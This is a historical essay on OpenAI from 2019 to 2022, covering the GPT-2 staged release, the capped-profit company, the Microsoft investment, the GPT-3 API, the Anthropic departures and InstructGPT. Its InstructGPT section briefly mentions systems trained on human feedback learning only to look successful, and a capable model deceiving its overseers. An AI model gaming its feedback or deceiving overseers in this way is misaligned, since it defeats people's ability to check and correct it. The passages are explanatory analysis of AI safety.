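On 14 February 2019, ten months after publishing the Charter, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that it thought too risky to publish in full. A language model learns to write by predicting the next word in a text. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 8 million web pages, and the model had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. It could continue a prompt coherently for a page or more, though it sometimes made mistakes such as describing fires burning under water.

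OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 model, its training data and its training code, releasing only a technical paper and a version about a twelfth of the size. The company explained in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that people could use GPT-2 to generate misleading news, impersonate others online, or automate abuse, spam and phishing. These dangers came from people misusing a current system rather than from a machine beyond human control, but OpenAI connected them to its Charter, quoting the line about publishing less for safety reasons. It called the decision an experiment and said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It conceded that some researchers could reproduce the model anyway, but hoped to give the field more time to discuss the consequences.

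OpenAI then released a 355-million-parameter version in May, a 774-million-parameter version in August and the full model in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports that during the nine-month staged release, OpenAI signed research agreements with four outside institutions and watched online forums for signs of misuse.

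Some of the results were reassuring. Researchers at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10, and the three larger versions scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91. The last gain was so small that OpenAI felt more inclined to release the largest version. But a terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadism. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, below the accuracy of 99.9% or more that OpenAI had said in August a usable detector would probably need. If a detector also wrongly flags 5% of human writing, and one post in a hundred is fake, it raises about five false alarms for every fake it catches.

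OpenAI published the full model anyway, reporting "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Withholding it had also become less useful, because by August the company had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. Staged release can fail much faster. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service, intending to release the model later, but somebody leaked it after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

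### Publicity or caution?

Many academic researchers thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger, and some suspected a publicity stunt, according to *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025). Their suspicion had some basis, since OpenAI had let a few news outlets try a demo of the model it was keeping from other researchers, and its post ended with an invitation to apply for jobs. A Reddit user jokingly asked whether to release a model trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that beginners practise on. A commenter in *Any response from OpenAI (or EA in general) about the Technology Review*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, agreed with the decision but thought OpenAI had announced it with an air of "it's too dangerous and powerful to release".

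The attention may even have worked against OpenAI's purpose. Solaiman and colleagues found people on forums discussing how to misuse GPT-2, though none seemed to have the skill to do much with it. They attributed the discussions, which had declined by mid-May, to press coverage of the launch.

Still, a wish for publicity explains what OpenAI did in February much better than what it did over the next nine months. It negotiated legal agreements with universities and measured the accuracy of detectors, work that gets little press coverage. OpenAI probably enjoyed the attention and also meant what it said about misuse.

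OpenAI later played down its caution over GPT-2, which it attributed in 2025 to its old belief that AGI would arrive in a sudden jump. Miles Brundage, who had worked on the release and later led OpenAI's policy research, wrote in remarks that Nolan reported that none of the caution had depended on expecting such a jump. He argued that OpenAI had released GPT-2 in steps and shared lessons at each one, which is how it now says it makes models safe. He worried that the new account made caution look like an old mistake, so that anyone who wanted to delay a model would need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

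The documents from 2019 mostly support Brundage. They discuss spam, fake news and the chance of replication, and they do not justify the decision by saying AGI might arrive suddenly. They also lend some support to OpenAI, which in November 2019 called the exercise a test case for developers of "future powerful models", a form of practice.

Safety and policy staff clearly influenced this release. Dario Amodei, Brundage and Jack Clark, who worked on policy, signed the February post alongside the model's developers. The later report lists its authors in order of contribution. Solaiman and Brundage are first, and Jeff Wu and Alec Radford, two of the model's main developers, are sixth and seventh.

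But delaying GPT-2's release was a small request. OpenAI had no product, so it lost no revenue, though it did lose goodwill among researchers who expected a laboratory with "open" in its name to publish its work. The delay applied only to publication, and in March OpenAI said it was continuing its research "at increased pace and scale". The episode therefore shows that safety and policy staff had real power to hold back a finished model, but not that they could slow work on the next one.

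Solaiman and colleagues also warned that someone would eventually have an incentive to offer synthetic text at scale through a public API, which lets users send requests to a model. They compared this to easy-to-use hacking tools and called it "a substantial threat". OpenAI launched its own API in 2020, although a company running such a service can at least cut off customers who abuse it.

### OpenAI LP

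On 11 March 2019, less than a month after announcing GPT-2, OpenAI said it had created a limited partnership called OpenAI LP. The nonprofit was the general partner and controlled the company, and investors and employees were limited partners who shared in the profits. OpenAI said it would need to invest billions of dollars in the coming years and knew of no existing legal structure that struck the right balance, so it had designed a hybrid, which it called a "capped-profit" company.

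The nonprofit's board controlled the new company, whose primary fiduciary obligation was to advance the aims of the Charter. Investors and employees signed agreements accepting that this obligation came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". As an extreme example, OpenAI said it was willing to merge with an organisation that shared its values to avoid a race, even if its investors received nothing.

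These agreements gave the Charter some of the legal weight it had lacked in 2018. An investor who lost money because OpenAI delayed a model would have had trouble suing, having agreed in writing that this could happen. But nobody could use the agreements to force caution on a board that didn't want it.

OpenAI also allowed only a minority of the board to hold financial stakes at one time, which on a board of eight meant at most three people. Only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where the interests of the limited partners might conflict with the mission, including any decision about payouts. If the three executives on the board, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, had all held stakes, the five outside directors would have made these decisions alone.

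One of those five was Reid Hoffman, whose charitable foundation had invested in the new company. The foundation's profits would not have made Hoffman richer, and OpenAI did not explain how its rule applied to such a stake.

Deciding what counts as a conflict is harder. A payout to investors clearly does, but a model's release date, which looks like a technical matter, can change the value of everyone's stake by more than a payout would. If nobody classed the release date as a conflict, directors with stakes could vote on it or, more likely, the executives would decide it without a vote. OpenAI also kept the right to change the whole arrangement, writing that "we may update our implementation as the world changes".

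### What a cap of 100 times means

OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in. Someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit.

Suppose the $10 million bought a claim on 1% of the company's profits (the 1% is invented for illustration). The investor would receive 1% of all the profit the company ever pays out, up to $1 billion, and the nonprofit would receive the rest of that 1%.

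| Total profit paid out | 1% of it | Investor receives | Nonprofit receives from this stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $100 million | $100 million | nothing |
| $100 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion | nothing |
| $300 billion | $3 billion | $1 billion | $2 billion |
| $1 trillion | $10 billion | $1 billion | $9 billion |

In this example the cap has no effect until OpenAI has paid out $100 billion. Until then, the investor is in the same position as an investor in any other company. Most startup investors would be delighted to get back ten times their money, and that return would still be far below the cap.

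OpenAI expected to go far past the cap, predicting that success would create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe to investors and staff. Many of its employees seem to have found this plausible. Hao (2020) reported in *The Messy, Secretive Reality behind OpenAI's Bid to Save the World* that in an annual staff vote, half the laboratory bet on AGI arriving within 15 years. To someone who believed that, agreeing to a cap meant giving up a vast fortune, while a skeptic would think the company was promising to give away money it would never have. Some critics saw the cap as a sales pitch, because a limit of 100 times their investment suggests to investors that such a return is within reach.

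The cap also did little to reduce the temptation to hurry. It affected who got the money only after an enormous success, and until then investors and employees still benefited from every extra dollar of profit. A cap of, say, three times the investment would have reduced the temptation more, because investors would soon have had nothing more to gain from an early launch. But OpenAI would have struggled to find investors for such a risky project on those terms.

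OpenAI said in 2019 that it expected the multiple to be lower in future rounds, as the risk to investors fell. Reports that later terms loosened the cap are hard to check because OpenAI negotiated it separately with each limited partner. The question matters much less since the company abandoned the cap in 2025.

### A stake for the staff

OpenAI LP had around 100 employees, nearly twice as many as the laboratory had in July 2017. The company described three main areas of work: capabilities (making AI systems able to do more), safety and policy. It did not say how many employees worked in each, so the number of safety staff is unknown. It mentioned no product or sales department. Altman became its full-time chief executive.

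Most of the staff moved from the nonprofit to the company, which could offer them what OpenAI called "startup-like equity". Their stakes, later known as profit participation units, gave them a contractual right to a portion of future profits rather than ownership of the company. Caps applied to employees as well as investors.

Giving employees a financial stake probably mattered more to the balance between safety and profit than the arrival of outside investors. A researcher could now gain financially from an early release, and so could the colleague responsible for telling her if the model wasn't ready. Someone who resigned in protest might also give up a valuable stake, depending on its terms. Brockman and Sutskever admitted that money had swayed them in 2017, and there is little reason to think their staff were immune, though this doesn't prove that any particular employee changed her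 mind about a risk because of money.

OpenAI told the public that its day-to-day work would not change. It believed it would create the most value by "focusing exclusively on developing new AI technologies, not commercial products". It said of earning a return, "we hope to figure that out only once we’ve created safe AGI", but it abandoned that plan a little over four months later.

### Microsoft's $1 billion

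On 22 July 2019 Microsoft announced that it was investing $1 billion in OpenAI, the sum that the founders had announced in 2015 and never raised. Microsoft would become OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, so OpenAI would rent computing power only from Microsoft, and the two companies would build new supercomputing technology together (OpenAI, 2019). OpenAI also needed to cover its costs. Brockman wrote that the most obvious way was to build a product, "but that would mean changing our focus". Instead, OpenAI would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them.

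Licensing was a compromise that let OpenAI earn money without hiring a sales force or answering customers' complaints, and its researchers could go on doing research. But it also meant that OpenAI now intended to earn money from its models before creating AGI, with Microsoft's help.

Brockman denied that this contradicted OpenAI's founding ideals. He told Fortune (2019) that the company had "the option but not the obligation" to license a particular technology, and that licensing was meant to fund the work on AGI. In principle, OpenAI kept the right to refuse to license a model it thought dangerous. But it was unclear how often it could afford to refuse, because it had just said that it needed billions of dollars and had chosen licensing as the way to cover its costs.

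The deal made sense for Microsoft even if AGI never arrived. Microsoft gained "a prominent cloud-computing customer", as the Los Angeles Times' *Microsoft to invest $1 billion in OpenAI* (2019) put it, and Fortune noted that some of the cash might come back as payments for cloud services. Neither company announced the cap on Microsoft's returns. If it was the same as the first investors' cap of 100 times their investment, Microsoft's $1 billion could have returned up to $100 billion.

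In the press release, Altman said it was crucial that AGI be "deployed safely and securely", and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, promised to keep AI safety "front and center". But Microsoft's three-point summary of the partnership covered supercomputers, the move to its cloud and the right to commercialise, and included no safety obligation. The companies announced no joint review of models before release and no condition under which Microsoft would have to wait.

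### Was there another way to raise the money?

OpenAI's strongest argument for the new structure was the price of computing. OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017, about a quarter of its expenses, according to tax filings that Reuters examined (AI Business, 2019). Microsoft's $1 billion was more than 100 times that amount, but OpenAI intended to spend faster than it had in 2017. It also had to compete for researchers, and as a nonprofit it had been losing them over pay.

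Altman testified in May 2026 that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise enough money to develop safe and powerful AI, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*. He was defending OpenAI against a lawsuit over its decision to adopt that structure, so his testimony alone is not conclusive. The fundraising record is stronger evidence for his claim. The nonprofit had raised less than half of its target for 2018, and no philanthropist is known to have offered anything near the sums it wanted.

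"The only way" is still too strong. Brockman's July 2017 timetable ended with OpenAI becoming a government project, and Musk had wanted to put it inside Tesla. OpenAI had good reasons to avoid both, since governments are slow and the other founders had just fought to keep Musk from taking control. But these were choices about who should control AGI, and the cost of chips didn't determine them. The need for investors also doesn't explain why the cap had to be 100 times the stake rather than 20, or why OpenAI had to buy its computing from its main investor.

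One could also argue that, even if only investors would pay for the race, OpenAI should have stayed out of it and remained a smaller laboratory, studying safety on models that others built. The founders had ruled this out in the Charter, which committed OpenAI to staying at the cutting edge. Altman's claim about money depends on that commitment.

In 2026, Musk's lawyers argued that Altman and Brockman had used the for-profit subsidiary to enrich themselves (Ruwitch, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations*). Brockman's later fortune is weak evidence about his motives in 2019, because even Microsoft's staff mostly doubted OpenAI's claims then. The financial incentives are a better ground for criticism, because they would affect honest people too. After 2019, being careful could cost OpenAI's employees money and weaken investors' confidence in the company.

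OpenAI had depended on a single backer before, and Musk had shown in 2017 how much trouble a large donor could cause by stopping his payments. Microsoft was a steadier source of money, but OpenAI relied on it for more than money. Microsoft also ran all the computers on which OpenAI trained its models and had preferred status in selling the results. OpenAI's board could lawfully have defied Microsoft on any question of safety, but if the relationship had then broken down, OpenAI would have had to find another investor and another supplier at the same time.

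### Karen Hao's report

Hao published her article in MIT Technology Review in February 2020, after three days in OpenAI's office and nearly three dozen interviews with current and former employees, collaborators, friends and outside experts. It is the fullest outside account of the laboratory in the year after the change. Hao found a gap between what OpenAI said in public and how it behaved in private. She wrote that it had let "a fierce competitiveness and mounting pressure for ever more funding" wear away its founding ideals, and that it was obsessed with secrecy, its image and the loyalty of its staff. Many interviewees insisted on anonymity because they were not authorised to speak or feared retaliation.

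The ideals Hao listed were transparency, openness and collaboration, but not safety. The difference matters because secrecy can serve safety. OpenAI had withheld GPT-2 for that reason and been criticized for it. But secrecy protects a company's lead over its rivals just as well, and outsiders who cannot see the research can't tell which purpose it serves. Hao's article is good evidence that OpenAI had become more closed and more competitive, but weaker evidence that safety researchers were losing arguments inside the company.

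Hao also reported that employees' pay depended partly on how well they had absorbed the Charter. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s flagging techno-utopianianism exposes tensions between business and public benefits* (2020), the document had taken on "a quasi-religious quality". Paying people for their devotion to a text that puts humanity ahead of investors suggests that the company wanted more than profit. But it also gave employees a reason to keep quiet if they thought the leadership was drifting away from the Charter, because that same leadership would have assessed their devotion to it.

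OpenAI had already answered much of this criticism before Hao published. It had said in the Charter, and again when it announced GPT-2, that safety concerns would lead it to publish less, and Brockman had defended commercial licensing as a way to pay for the mission. On the Effective Altruism Forum, even people worried about AI risk disagreed about the article. One participant approvingly cited the computer scientist Rao Kambhampati, a past critic of OpenAI, who thought the article had the tone of a hit piece but revealed nothing to justify it. Another replied that the article's complaints were fair, because people will expect a laboratory called OpenAI to be open and most would never learn that the Charter had changed the policy.

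## 2020 to mid-2022: GPT-3, the first product staff and the departures to Anthropic

### Why GPT-3 had buyers

Before 2020, OpenAI's best-known results, such as a program that could only play Dota 2 and a robot hand that turned a Rubik's cube, were nearly impossible to sell. In May 2020 OpenAI described GPT-3, a language model built much like GPT-2 but with 175 billion parameters instead of 1.5 billion.

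GPT-3 was trained to predict the next word, as GPT-2 had been, but at its larger size it became good at doing a job from a few examples, which had obvious commercial value. If a user typed three customer complaints, each labeled "billing" or "delivery", and then a fourth, GPT-3 could often label it. It could often translate an English sentence into French after being shown three translations. Previously, a company that wanted either service would have collected a large set of examples and trained a separate model. Now one model could do both jobs, and the customer didn't need to know anything about machine learning.

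The cost of running GPT-3 also helped OpenAI sell access to it. OpenAI (2020) pointed out that only larger companies could afford to run its largest models. Most firms could therefore only rent GPT-3, whereas anyone with a decent computer could download GPT-2 without paying OpenAI.

### The API and its conditions

OpenAI released GPT-3 on 11 June 2020 through a commercial API that returned text in response to text. The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) noted that OpenAI had once withheld its text generator for fear of misuse and now wanted to sell one. Access was free for the first two months but limited to people OpenAI had approved. Early users included Reddit, the study-aid company Quizlet, and researchers at the Middlebury Institute, which had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2.

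Fifteen months earlier, OpenAI had said it would focus on new technology rather than commercial products. It now called such products "one of the ways to make sure we have enough funding to succeed". Its researchers had warned about this kind of service in 2019. OpenAI replied that an API was safer than publishing the model, because it could cut off customers who misused the service but could not recall a model that people had already downloaded.

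OpenAI also required a review before a customer's application went live. It asked who would use the application, how the customer planned to deal with misuse, and how open-ended the application was. OpenAI was most wary of tools that let anyone produce unlimited text from any prompt, and preferred applications that limited the length or topic of the output or had a person check it. It promised to cut off anyone using GPT-3 for spam, harassment, radicalisation or fake grassroots campaigns.

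OpenAI lost some customers because of these restrictions, but they dealt with the misuse of a current product, as did most of the outside research that OpenAI supported through the API. OpenAI's academic programme had tens of thousands of applicants by September. It admitted very few and gave priority to work on fairness and representation. The review did not cover OpenAI's own plans for larger models.

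On 22 September 2020 OpenAI licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft, its investor since 2019, for use in Microsoft's own products (OpenAI, 2020). Other customers kept their access through the API. Musk wrote on Twitter that the deal seemed like the opposite of open. It also weakened OpenAI's safety argument, which relied on being able to cut off customers who misused the model, such as spammers. OpenAI could hardly cut off Microsoft, which owned the computers GPT-3 ran on.

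### The first product staff

OpenAI now needed people to answer customers, review applications and keep the service running. The first people to lead this work already worked at OpenAI. Mira Murati, who had been a product manager at Tesla before joining OpenAI, led the introduction of the API. Peter Welinder, who wrote the launch announcement with her and Brockman, had worked on OpenAI's robots.

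OpenAI had around 100 employees in March 2019 and had at least tripled its staff by the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. This estimate is based on The Star's *OpenAI, still haunted by its chaotic past, is trying to grow up*, a 2024 New York Times report, which put the staff at more than 1,700 and said that 80% had started after the release. The other 20%, about 340 people, must have joined earlier. The growth was larger if one counts people who had left before the report. It is not publicly known how many of the newcomers worked on products.

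In June 2020 OpenAI told the public, including potential recruits, that selling access to its models would pay for research, safety and policy work, and that watching customers use them would teach it how to release later models safely. That December, Murati said OpenAI would use its models in products to "gain experience with safe deployment". Someone who joined in 2021 to look after API customers could therefore sincerely believe she was doing safety work.

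Product staff could change the company even if they cared about safety as much as their colleagues did. An employee whose job is to keep customers happy will hear complaints about slow service or annoying rules and pass them on. She is much less likely to hear from people who are glad that OpenAI delayed a model. As the number of such jobs grows, more people argue for speed, even if everyone hired agrees with the Charter.

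### Researchers, safety people and the startup

Accounts of OpenAI in these years usually distinguish three groups: researchers who wanted to find out how capable the models could become, safety staff who worried about the consequences, and people on the product or startup side who wanted the public to use the technology. Altman saw similar divisions and called the company's factions "tribes" in a 2019 email to staff, Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic in November 2023.

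In *The Decadelong Feud Shaping the Future of AI*, a March 2026 investigation for The Wall Street Journal, Hagey reported that colleagues called the safety group around Dario Amodei "the pandas", after the panda outfit he wore to his sister Daniela's wedding. Kevin Roose, who interviewed more than 150 people for a September 2026 Atlantic article, described the group less affectionately. According to 龙's Chinese summary of the article, *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事*, the group had private Slack channels and jargon that outsiders couldn't follow. A former colleague told Roose that Amodei would declare a course of action morally right on safety grounds, which ended the argument and infuriated everyone else.

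That complaint suggests that in 2020 people at OpenAI could still win an argument by appealing to safety. It also suggests that some staff had begun to see such appeals as one faction's way of getting what it wanted, and so might not take a real alarm seriously later.

Amodei doesn't fit well into any of the three groups. He was the company's best-known safety researcher, but he also led the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3, and few people did more to create what the product side was selling. In 2017 he had written a 26-page internal paper arguing that machine intelligence depends mostly on scale.

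### Disputes over who got GPT-3

The known arguments about releasing GPT-3 were over who should have access and who should decide. According to 龙's summary of Roose's reporting, Amodei asked Altman for the list of approved customers during the private test. Altman sent him one, but Amodei later claimed to have found a longer list that Altman had never mentioned. That year Altman also met the rapper Kanye West and proposed letting him try GPT-3, but Jack Clark, the policy director, stopped this.

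The story about the list is one side's allegation, and it may have a mundane explanation, such as an update that nobody forwarded. If it is accurate, it matters more than it seems to. OpenAI was telling the public that GPT-3 was safe to offer because it vetted the users, and a senior safety researcher cannot check the vetting without knowing who the users are.

According to Roose, Amodei's conditions for staying at OpenAI eventually included a veto for the safety team over new product launches. He expected Altman to refuse and hoped to push him into a compromise. OpenAI had a customer review and a board that could in theory overrule anyone, but it had no safety team with the power to stop a launch, and Altman did not agree to create one.

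### Who left, and when

On 29 December 2020 OpenAI (2020) announced that Amodei, its vice-president of research, was leaving after nearly five years, and that he and "a handful of OpenAI colleagues" were planning a new project. The announcement includes remarks he made to staff earlier that month, in which he thanked Altman and said, "We share the same goal of safe artificial general intelligence". The project became Anthropic, now OpenAI's main rival.

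OpenAI's own announcement settles the date of Amodei's departure as late 2020, but news reports have given three different dates. The New York Times article in The Star puts it in early 2022, more than a year too late. An earlier Times passage, which Willison quotes in *Before Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Board Was Divided and Feuding*, gives 2021. That date is easier to defend, because several people followed Amodei out in January and February 2021 and the new company became publicly known that year. Reuters, in Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI*, correctly gives late 2020.

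The number of people who left with Amodei depends on when one stops counting. In Roose's account, Amodei told a video meeting of the whole staff that he and six other leaders were resigning. Clark typed "I love you all" into the chat, and then OpenAI cut all seven off from the meeting, their email and their laptops. A Bloomberg interviewer, in Mint's *Why argue with someone you don't trust?*, counted Amodei, his sister and nine others. Hagey counts the siblings and "nearly a dozen other employees". These figures are compatible because the two sides had agreed that the leavers could recruit from OpenAI for several weeks and would then stop for a year.

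The dozen people who left were perhaps a tenth of the company, but they included much of its safety leadership and some of the people who best understood how to build the next model. Daniela Amodei was vice-president of safety and policy. Clark ran policy, and Chris Olah led the research on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Tom Brown had led the engineering of GPT-3. Sam McCandlish and Jared Kaplan, a physicist who consulted for OpenAI, had studied scaling laws, the regular pattern by which language models improve with more data and computing power.

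Others left for different reasons. Christiano, one of the inventors of RLHF, left in January 2021 and started an independent research centre. Jan Leike, who had worked with him on the original RLHF experiments while at DeepMind, joined OpenAI that month to lead its alignment team, so that work continued. Holden Karnofsky, who was married to Daniela Amodei, left the board in 2021 because of the conflict of interest. Helen Toner, a policy researcher who had worked for him at Open Philanthropy, joined the board that September.

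### OpenAI's account

OpenAI described the split as a friendly difference of emphasis. It said the new project "will probably focus less on product development and more on research". Altman said he looked forward to working with its founders for years to come and that OpenAI's focus on safety research had "never been stronger".

The announcement is weak evidence of why they left. According to Roose, the two sides had hired lawyers, negotiated what they called a "divorce" and promised not to disparage each other in public. If so, neither Altman nor Amodei was free to criticize the other in the announcement. Reuters found that many employees saw the departures as a rebuke of Altman's approach.

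The same announcement included a management change that probably mattered more than the compliments. To integrate research, product and safety more closely, OpenAI made Murati senior vice-president of research, product and partnerships. Altman said that making AI safer was "a key part of Mira's new role". Amodei had asked for a safety team that could say no to the people launching products, but OpenAI made Murati, who had just launched a product, responsible for both safety and products. An executive in charge of both can delay a product for safety's sake without fighting another department, but she has to set back her own product goals to do it.

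### Commerce, distrust or rivalry?

The most common explanation for the departures is commercial pressure. According to the Times article, the researchers worried that OpenAI was pushing technology into the market "before proper guardrails were in place". Amodei's disputes over GPT-3 support this, as does a long memo from his last weeks at OpenAI, which Hagey describes. In it, he distinguished "market" companies such as OpenAI, which hope to improve the world by selling products, from "public-good" companies, which study the dangers and opportunities of AGI. He thought the ideal mix was 75% public good and 25% market.

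Dario Amodei wanted OpenAI to be one-quarter commercial, so he did not object to all commercial work. In a podcast interview reported in NDTV's *Anthropic Co-Founder Dario Amodei Explains Why He Left Sam Altman's OpenAI*, he said that he and his colleagues had urged the leadership to make models bigger, and that OpenAI had largely agreed. He left because he doubted that it was serious about doing so in the right way, even though it talked about it. He advised anyone in that position, "Don't argue with someone else's vision."

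Rivalry explains a good deal of the departures. After the researcher Alec Radford laid the groundwork for the GPT models, Brockman wanted to join the language project. Dario Amodei, then research director, didn't want him on it. Daniela Amodei, who was running the project with Radford, offered to step down rather than let him in. Dario also resented hearing late that Altman and Brockman were going to meet Barack Obama, and hearing Brockman discuss the Charter on a podcast when he thought he had contributed more to it himself. In November 2019 Altman promoted Dario to vice-president and told the board that Dario would get as much publicity as Brockman and Sutskever. In return, Dario agreed "not to denigrate projects he doesn't believe in that others want to bet ...".

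Disputes over credit and job titles are common in ordinary companies, and these could have arisen without any disagreement about whether AI might end the world. By March 2020 relations among the executives were so bad that Altman had them write reviews of one another, and Brockman's review of Daniela Amodei led to another fight.

Still, safety had been part of the quarrels from the beginning. In 2017 Brockman had suggested raising money by selling AGI to governments (according to Hagey, the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council). Amodei thought this was close to treason and considered quitting. That December he wrote to Brockman, Sutskever and other executives that the plan would worsen an arms race. OpenAI told The Atlantic that it had briefly considered becoming an international project but had never considered selling AGI to any country. Amodei's email shows that he, at least, believed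 the proposal was real, and he wrote it long before he had a company of his own to promote.

Distrust of Altman best explains why Amodei stopped trying to settle these arguments from the inside. In 2018 he had agreed to stay only if Brockman and Sutskever would not be in charge. He then learned that Altman had told them they could fire Altman himself if he did a bad job. During the 2019 negotiations with Microsoft, Amodei wanted to protect the Charter's promise to stop competing with a safer project and assist it. He thought OpenAI would most likely keep that promise through a merger, so he insisted that Microsoft have no veto over one. Altman told him that Microsoft had refused. According to Roose, Amodei believed that Altman had conceded the point or never raised it, and had then lied to him.

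Either Amodei was right that OpenAI had weakened its most unusual safety commitment to get its first large commercial deal, or he had come to assume the worst about everything Altman told him. In both cases, they could no longer work together. Amodei was still giving this reason in June 2026, when he said in the Bloomberg interview reported by Mint that he saw no point in arguing with a person whose vision he didn't share and whom he didn't trust.

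His terms for staying fit this explanation too. He refused to work with Brockman, and he wanted to report directly to the board as well as hold the safety veto, which suggests that he didn't trust Altman. According to three people cited in the Times passage that Willison quotes, members of the group had gone to the board to try to push Altman out, and left after they failed. Altman had earlier accused the Amodeis of encouraging colleagues to send the board complaints about him, which they denied.

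Most of this account comes from interviews given years later by people at two companies that were competing for customers and investors. Anthropic's staff had a particular reason to remember a break over principle, since the company presents itself as the safer alternative. Its handling of its chatbot Claude is one early sign that the difference was more than marketing. Anthropic trained the first version in early 2022 and, it later said, kept it from the public to do safety research. That is the company's own explanation, but it did lose the chance to be first by waiting.

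### The case for gradual release

The people who stayed had a serious argument for selling GPT-3. Nobody can foresee every harmful use of a new technology in a laboratory, and the unforeseen ones appear when large numbers of people use it. A weak model can do only limited damage, so it is better to learn from its misuse than to keep everything secret and then release a powerful model to a world with no experience of such models. OpenAI made an early version of this case in June 2020, when it said that powerful systems would be "hard to get right" and that working with customers would show what went wrong in practice.

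Some evidence suggests that releasing GPT-3 taught OpenAI about misuse faster than internal discussion would have. In March 2022 OpenAI published *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse*, which looked back on nearly two years of the API. Before the launch, OpenAI had mainly feared disinformation campaigns. In practice it stopped hundreds of people who were trying to misuse GPT-3 for more varied and often shabbier purposes, including advertisements for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. OpenAI had not expected some of these to be so common.

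The argument for gradual release works only if a dangerous model misbehaves in ways that weaker models have already shown, and in the hard case for alignment it might not. Someone who has spent two years catching medical spam has learned a lot about spammers, but not how to tell whether a model more capable than himself is deceiving him. The argument is therefore much stronger for misuse than for loss of control. Gradual release also requires the developer to act on what it learns and to leave enough time between models to do so.

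Critics also say that each release speeds up the competition. A forum question from late 2020, *How should OpenAI communicate about the commercial*, raised the possibility that the API's visible success would encourage rivals to invest in large models, though its author called this a naive view. The view has some merit, because tens of thousands of applications in three months showed every technology company that there was a market. OpenAI's revenue would also help it build the next model sooner, and its competitors would try to do the same, shortening the period in which everyone is supposed to learn from small mistakes.

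OpenAI could reply that the GPT-3 paper had already revealed the important secret, and that the API added little. Gwern, a writer who follows the field closely, observes in his commentary *Is OpenAI OK?* that almost everyone ignored the evidence for scaling until well after GPT-3. Once scaling had worked, others could simply follow. This partly supports the reply, since anyone could read the scientific result. But a company's directors will approve a much larger budget for a business than for an interesting paper, and the API turned the research into a business.

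The departures, which came from a disagreement about how to develop AI safely, had produced a second company that could build models like GPT-3, run by people who knew how OpenAI had done it. Amodei's group had good reasons to think that OpenAI needed a more careful rival, but by starting one they had also added a competitor to the kind of race the Charter had warned about.

### InstructGPT

OpenAI's alignment researchers also contributed to the product. GPT-3 was awkward to use because it continued text instead of following instructions. Asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it might produce a list of similar requests, since that was a plausible continuation. In January 2022 OpenAI replaced it as the API's default with InstructGPT, a set of models trained to do what the user asked.

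The method was RLHF, which researchers had used to train a simulated robot to do backflips. About 40 contractors first wrote examples of good answers, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt. As with the robot, a reward model learned to predict these rankings, and OpenAI trained the language model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly. Many of the prompts came from customers of the API, so the alignment research used data from the commercial product.

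Long Ouyang, Jeff Wu and colleagues reported in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) that people preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of the original GPT-3, which was the same size, about 85% of the time. People even preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. On tasks such as summarising a given text, the InstructGPT models made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

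This was a very good result for the business, because a model less than a hundredth of the size is far cheaper to run and customers liked it better. It was also a good result for alignment, because the researchers had taken a system that didn't follow its users' intentions and trained it to follow them.

A model that followed its users' intentions could still be unsafe. InstructGPT was less toxic than GPT-3 when the researchers asked for a respectful answer, but more toxic when they asked for a toxic one, because it had become better at following instructions. The contractors had also put helpfulness to the user ahead of truth and harmlessness when producing the training data, although the researchers reversed that order in the final tests. Nobody had yet solved the older problem that a system trained on human feedback could learn to only look successful, like the robot hand that seemed to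 be holding the object.

Safety staff are difficult to count after this point, as the paper's list of 20 authors shows. It includes Leike, who ran the alignment team; Christiano, who had left to work on extreme risks; and Welinder, who had helped to launch the API. Counting all 20 as safety researchers suggests that OpenAI was investing heavily in safety, but counting only those worried about AI beyond human control gives a much smaller number. The API had offered customers a way to improve a model with human feedback as early as June 2020, so safety and product work had overlapped from the beginning.

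Gwern concludes from this that if safety research keeps making models more useful, as RLHF did, even companies that care only about capability should hire safety researchers rather than drive them away. But this argument applies only to safety research that happens to produce something customers want. A test that shows a model is too dangerous to release doesn't do that, and a company can neglect such tests for years while expanding the research that improves its products.

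### The Deployment Safety Board

Because Microsoft held a licence, OpenAI could not supervise it as it supervised other customers. In 2021 the two companies set up a joint review process under a Deployment Safety Board, which Microsoft described in an October 2023 statement of its AI safety policies. The companies had agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model's first release. Staff then documented for the board the risks they had found, how they had measured them and what they had done about them, sometimes with the help of outside testers. Microsoft said it had wanted a thorough review process in place well before any law required one.

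This was a clear improvement on the 2019 deal, whose announcement included no safety obligation. A dangerous model would now have to pass review by people from two companies, and one company might notice a danger the other had missed. The board's remit covered misuse and also alignment, which the API's customer reviews did not cover.

The board had power only because the two companies agreed to respect it. Its members worked for those companies, which both stood to gain from a release, and neither the public nor a regulator took part in the process. The board could review a finished model, but it had no say over whether OpenAI should train a larger one. It also relied on each company to submit its models, and Microsoft failed to do so before a test in India in late 2022.

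## Late 2022 to autumn 2023: ChatGPT and the hiring surge

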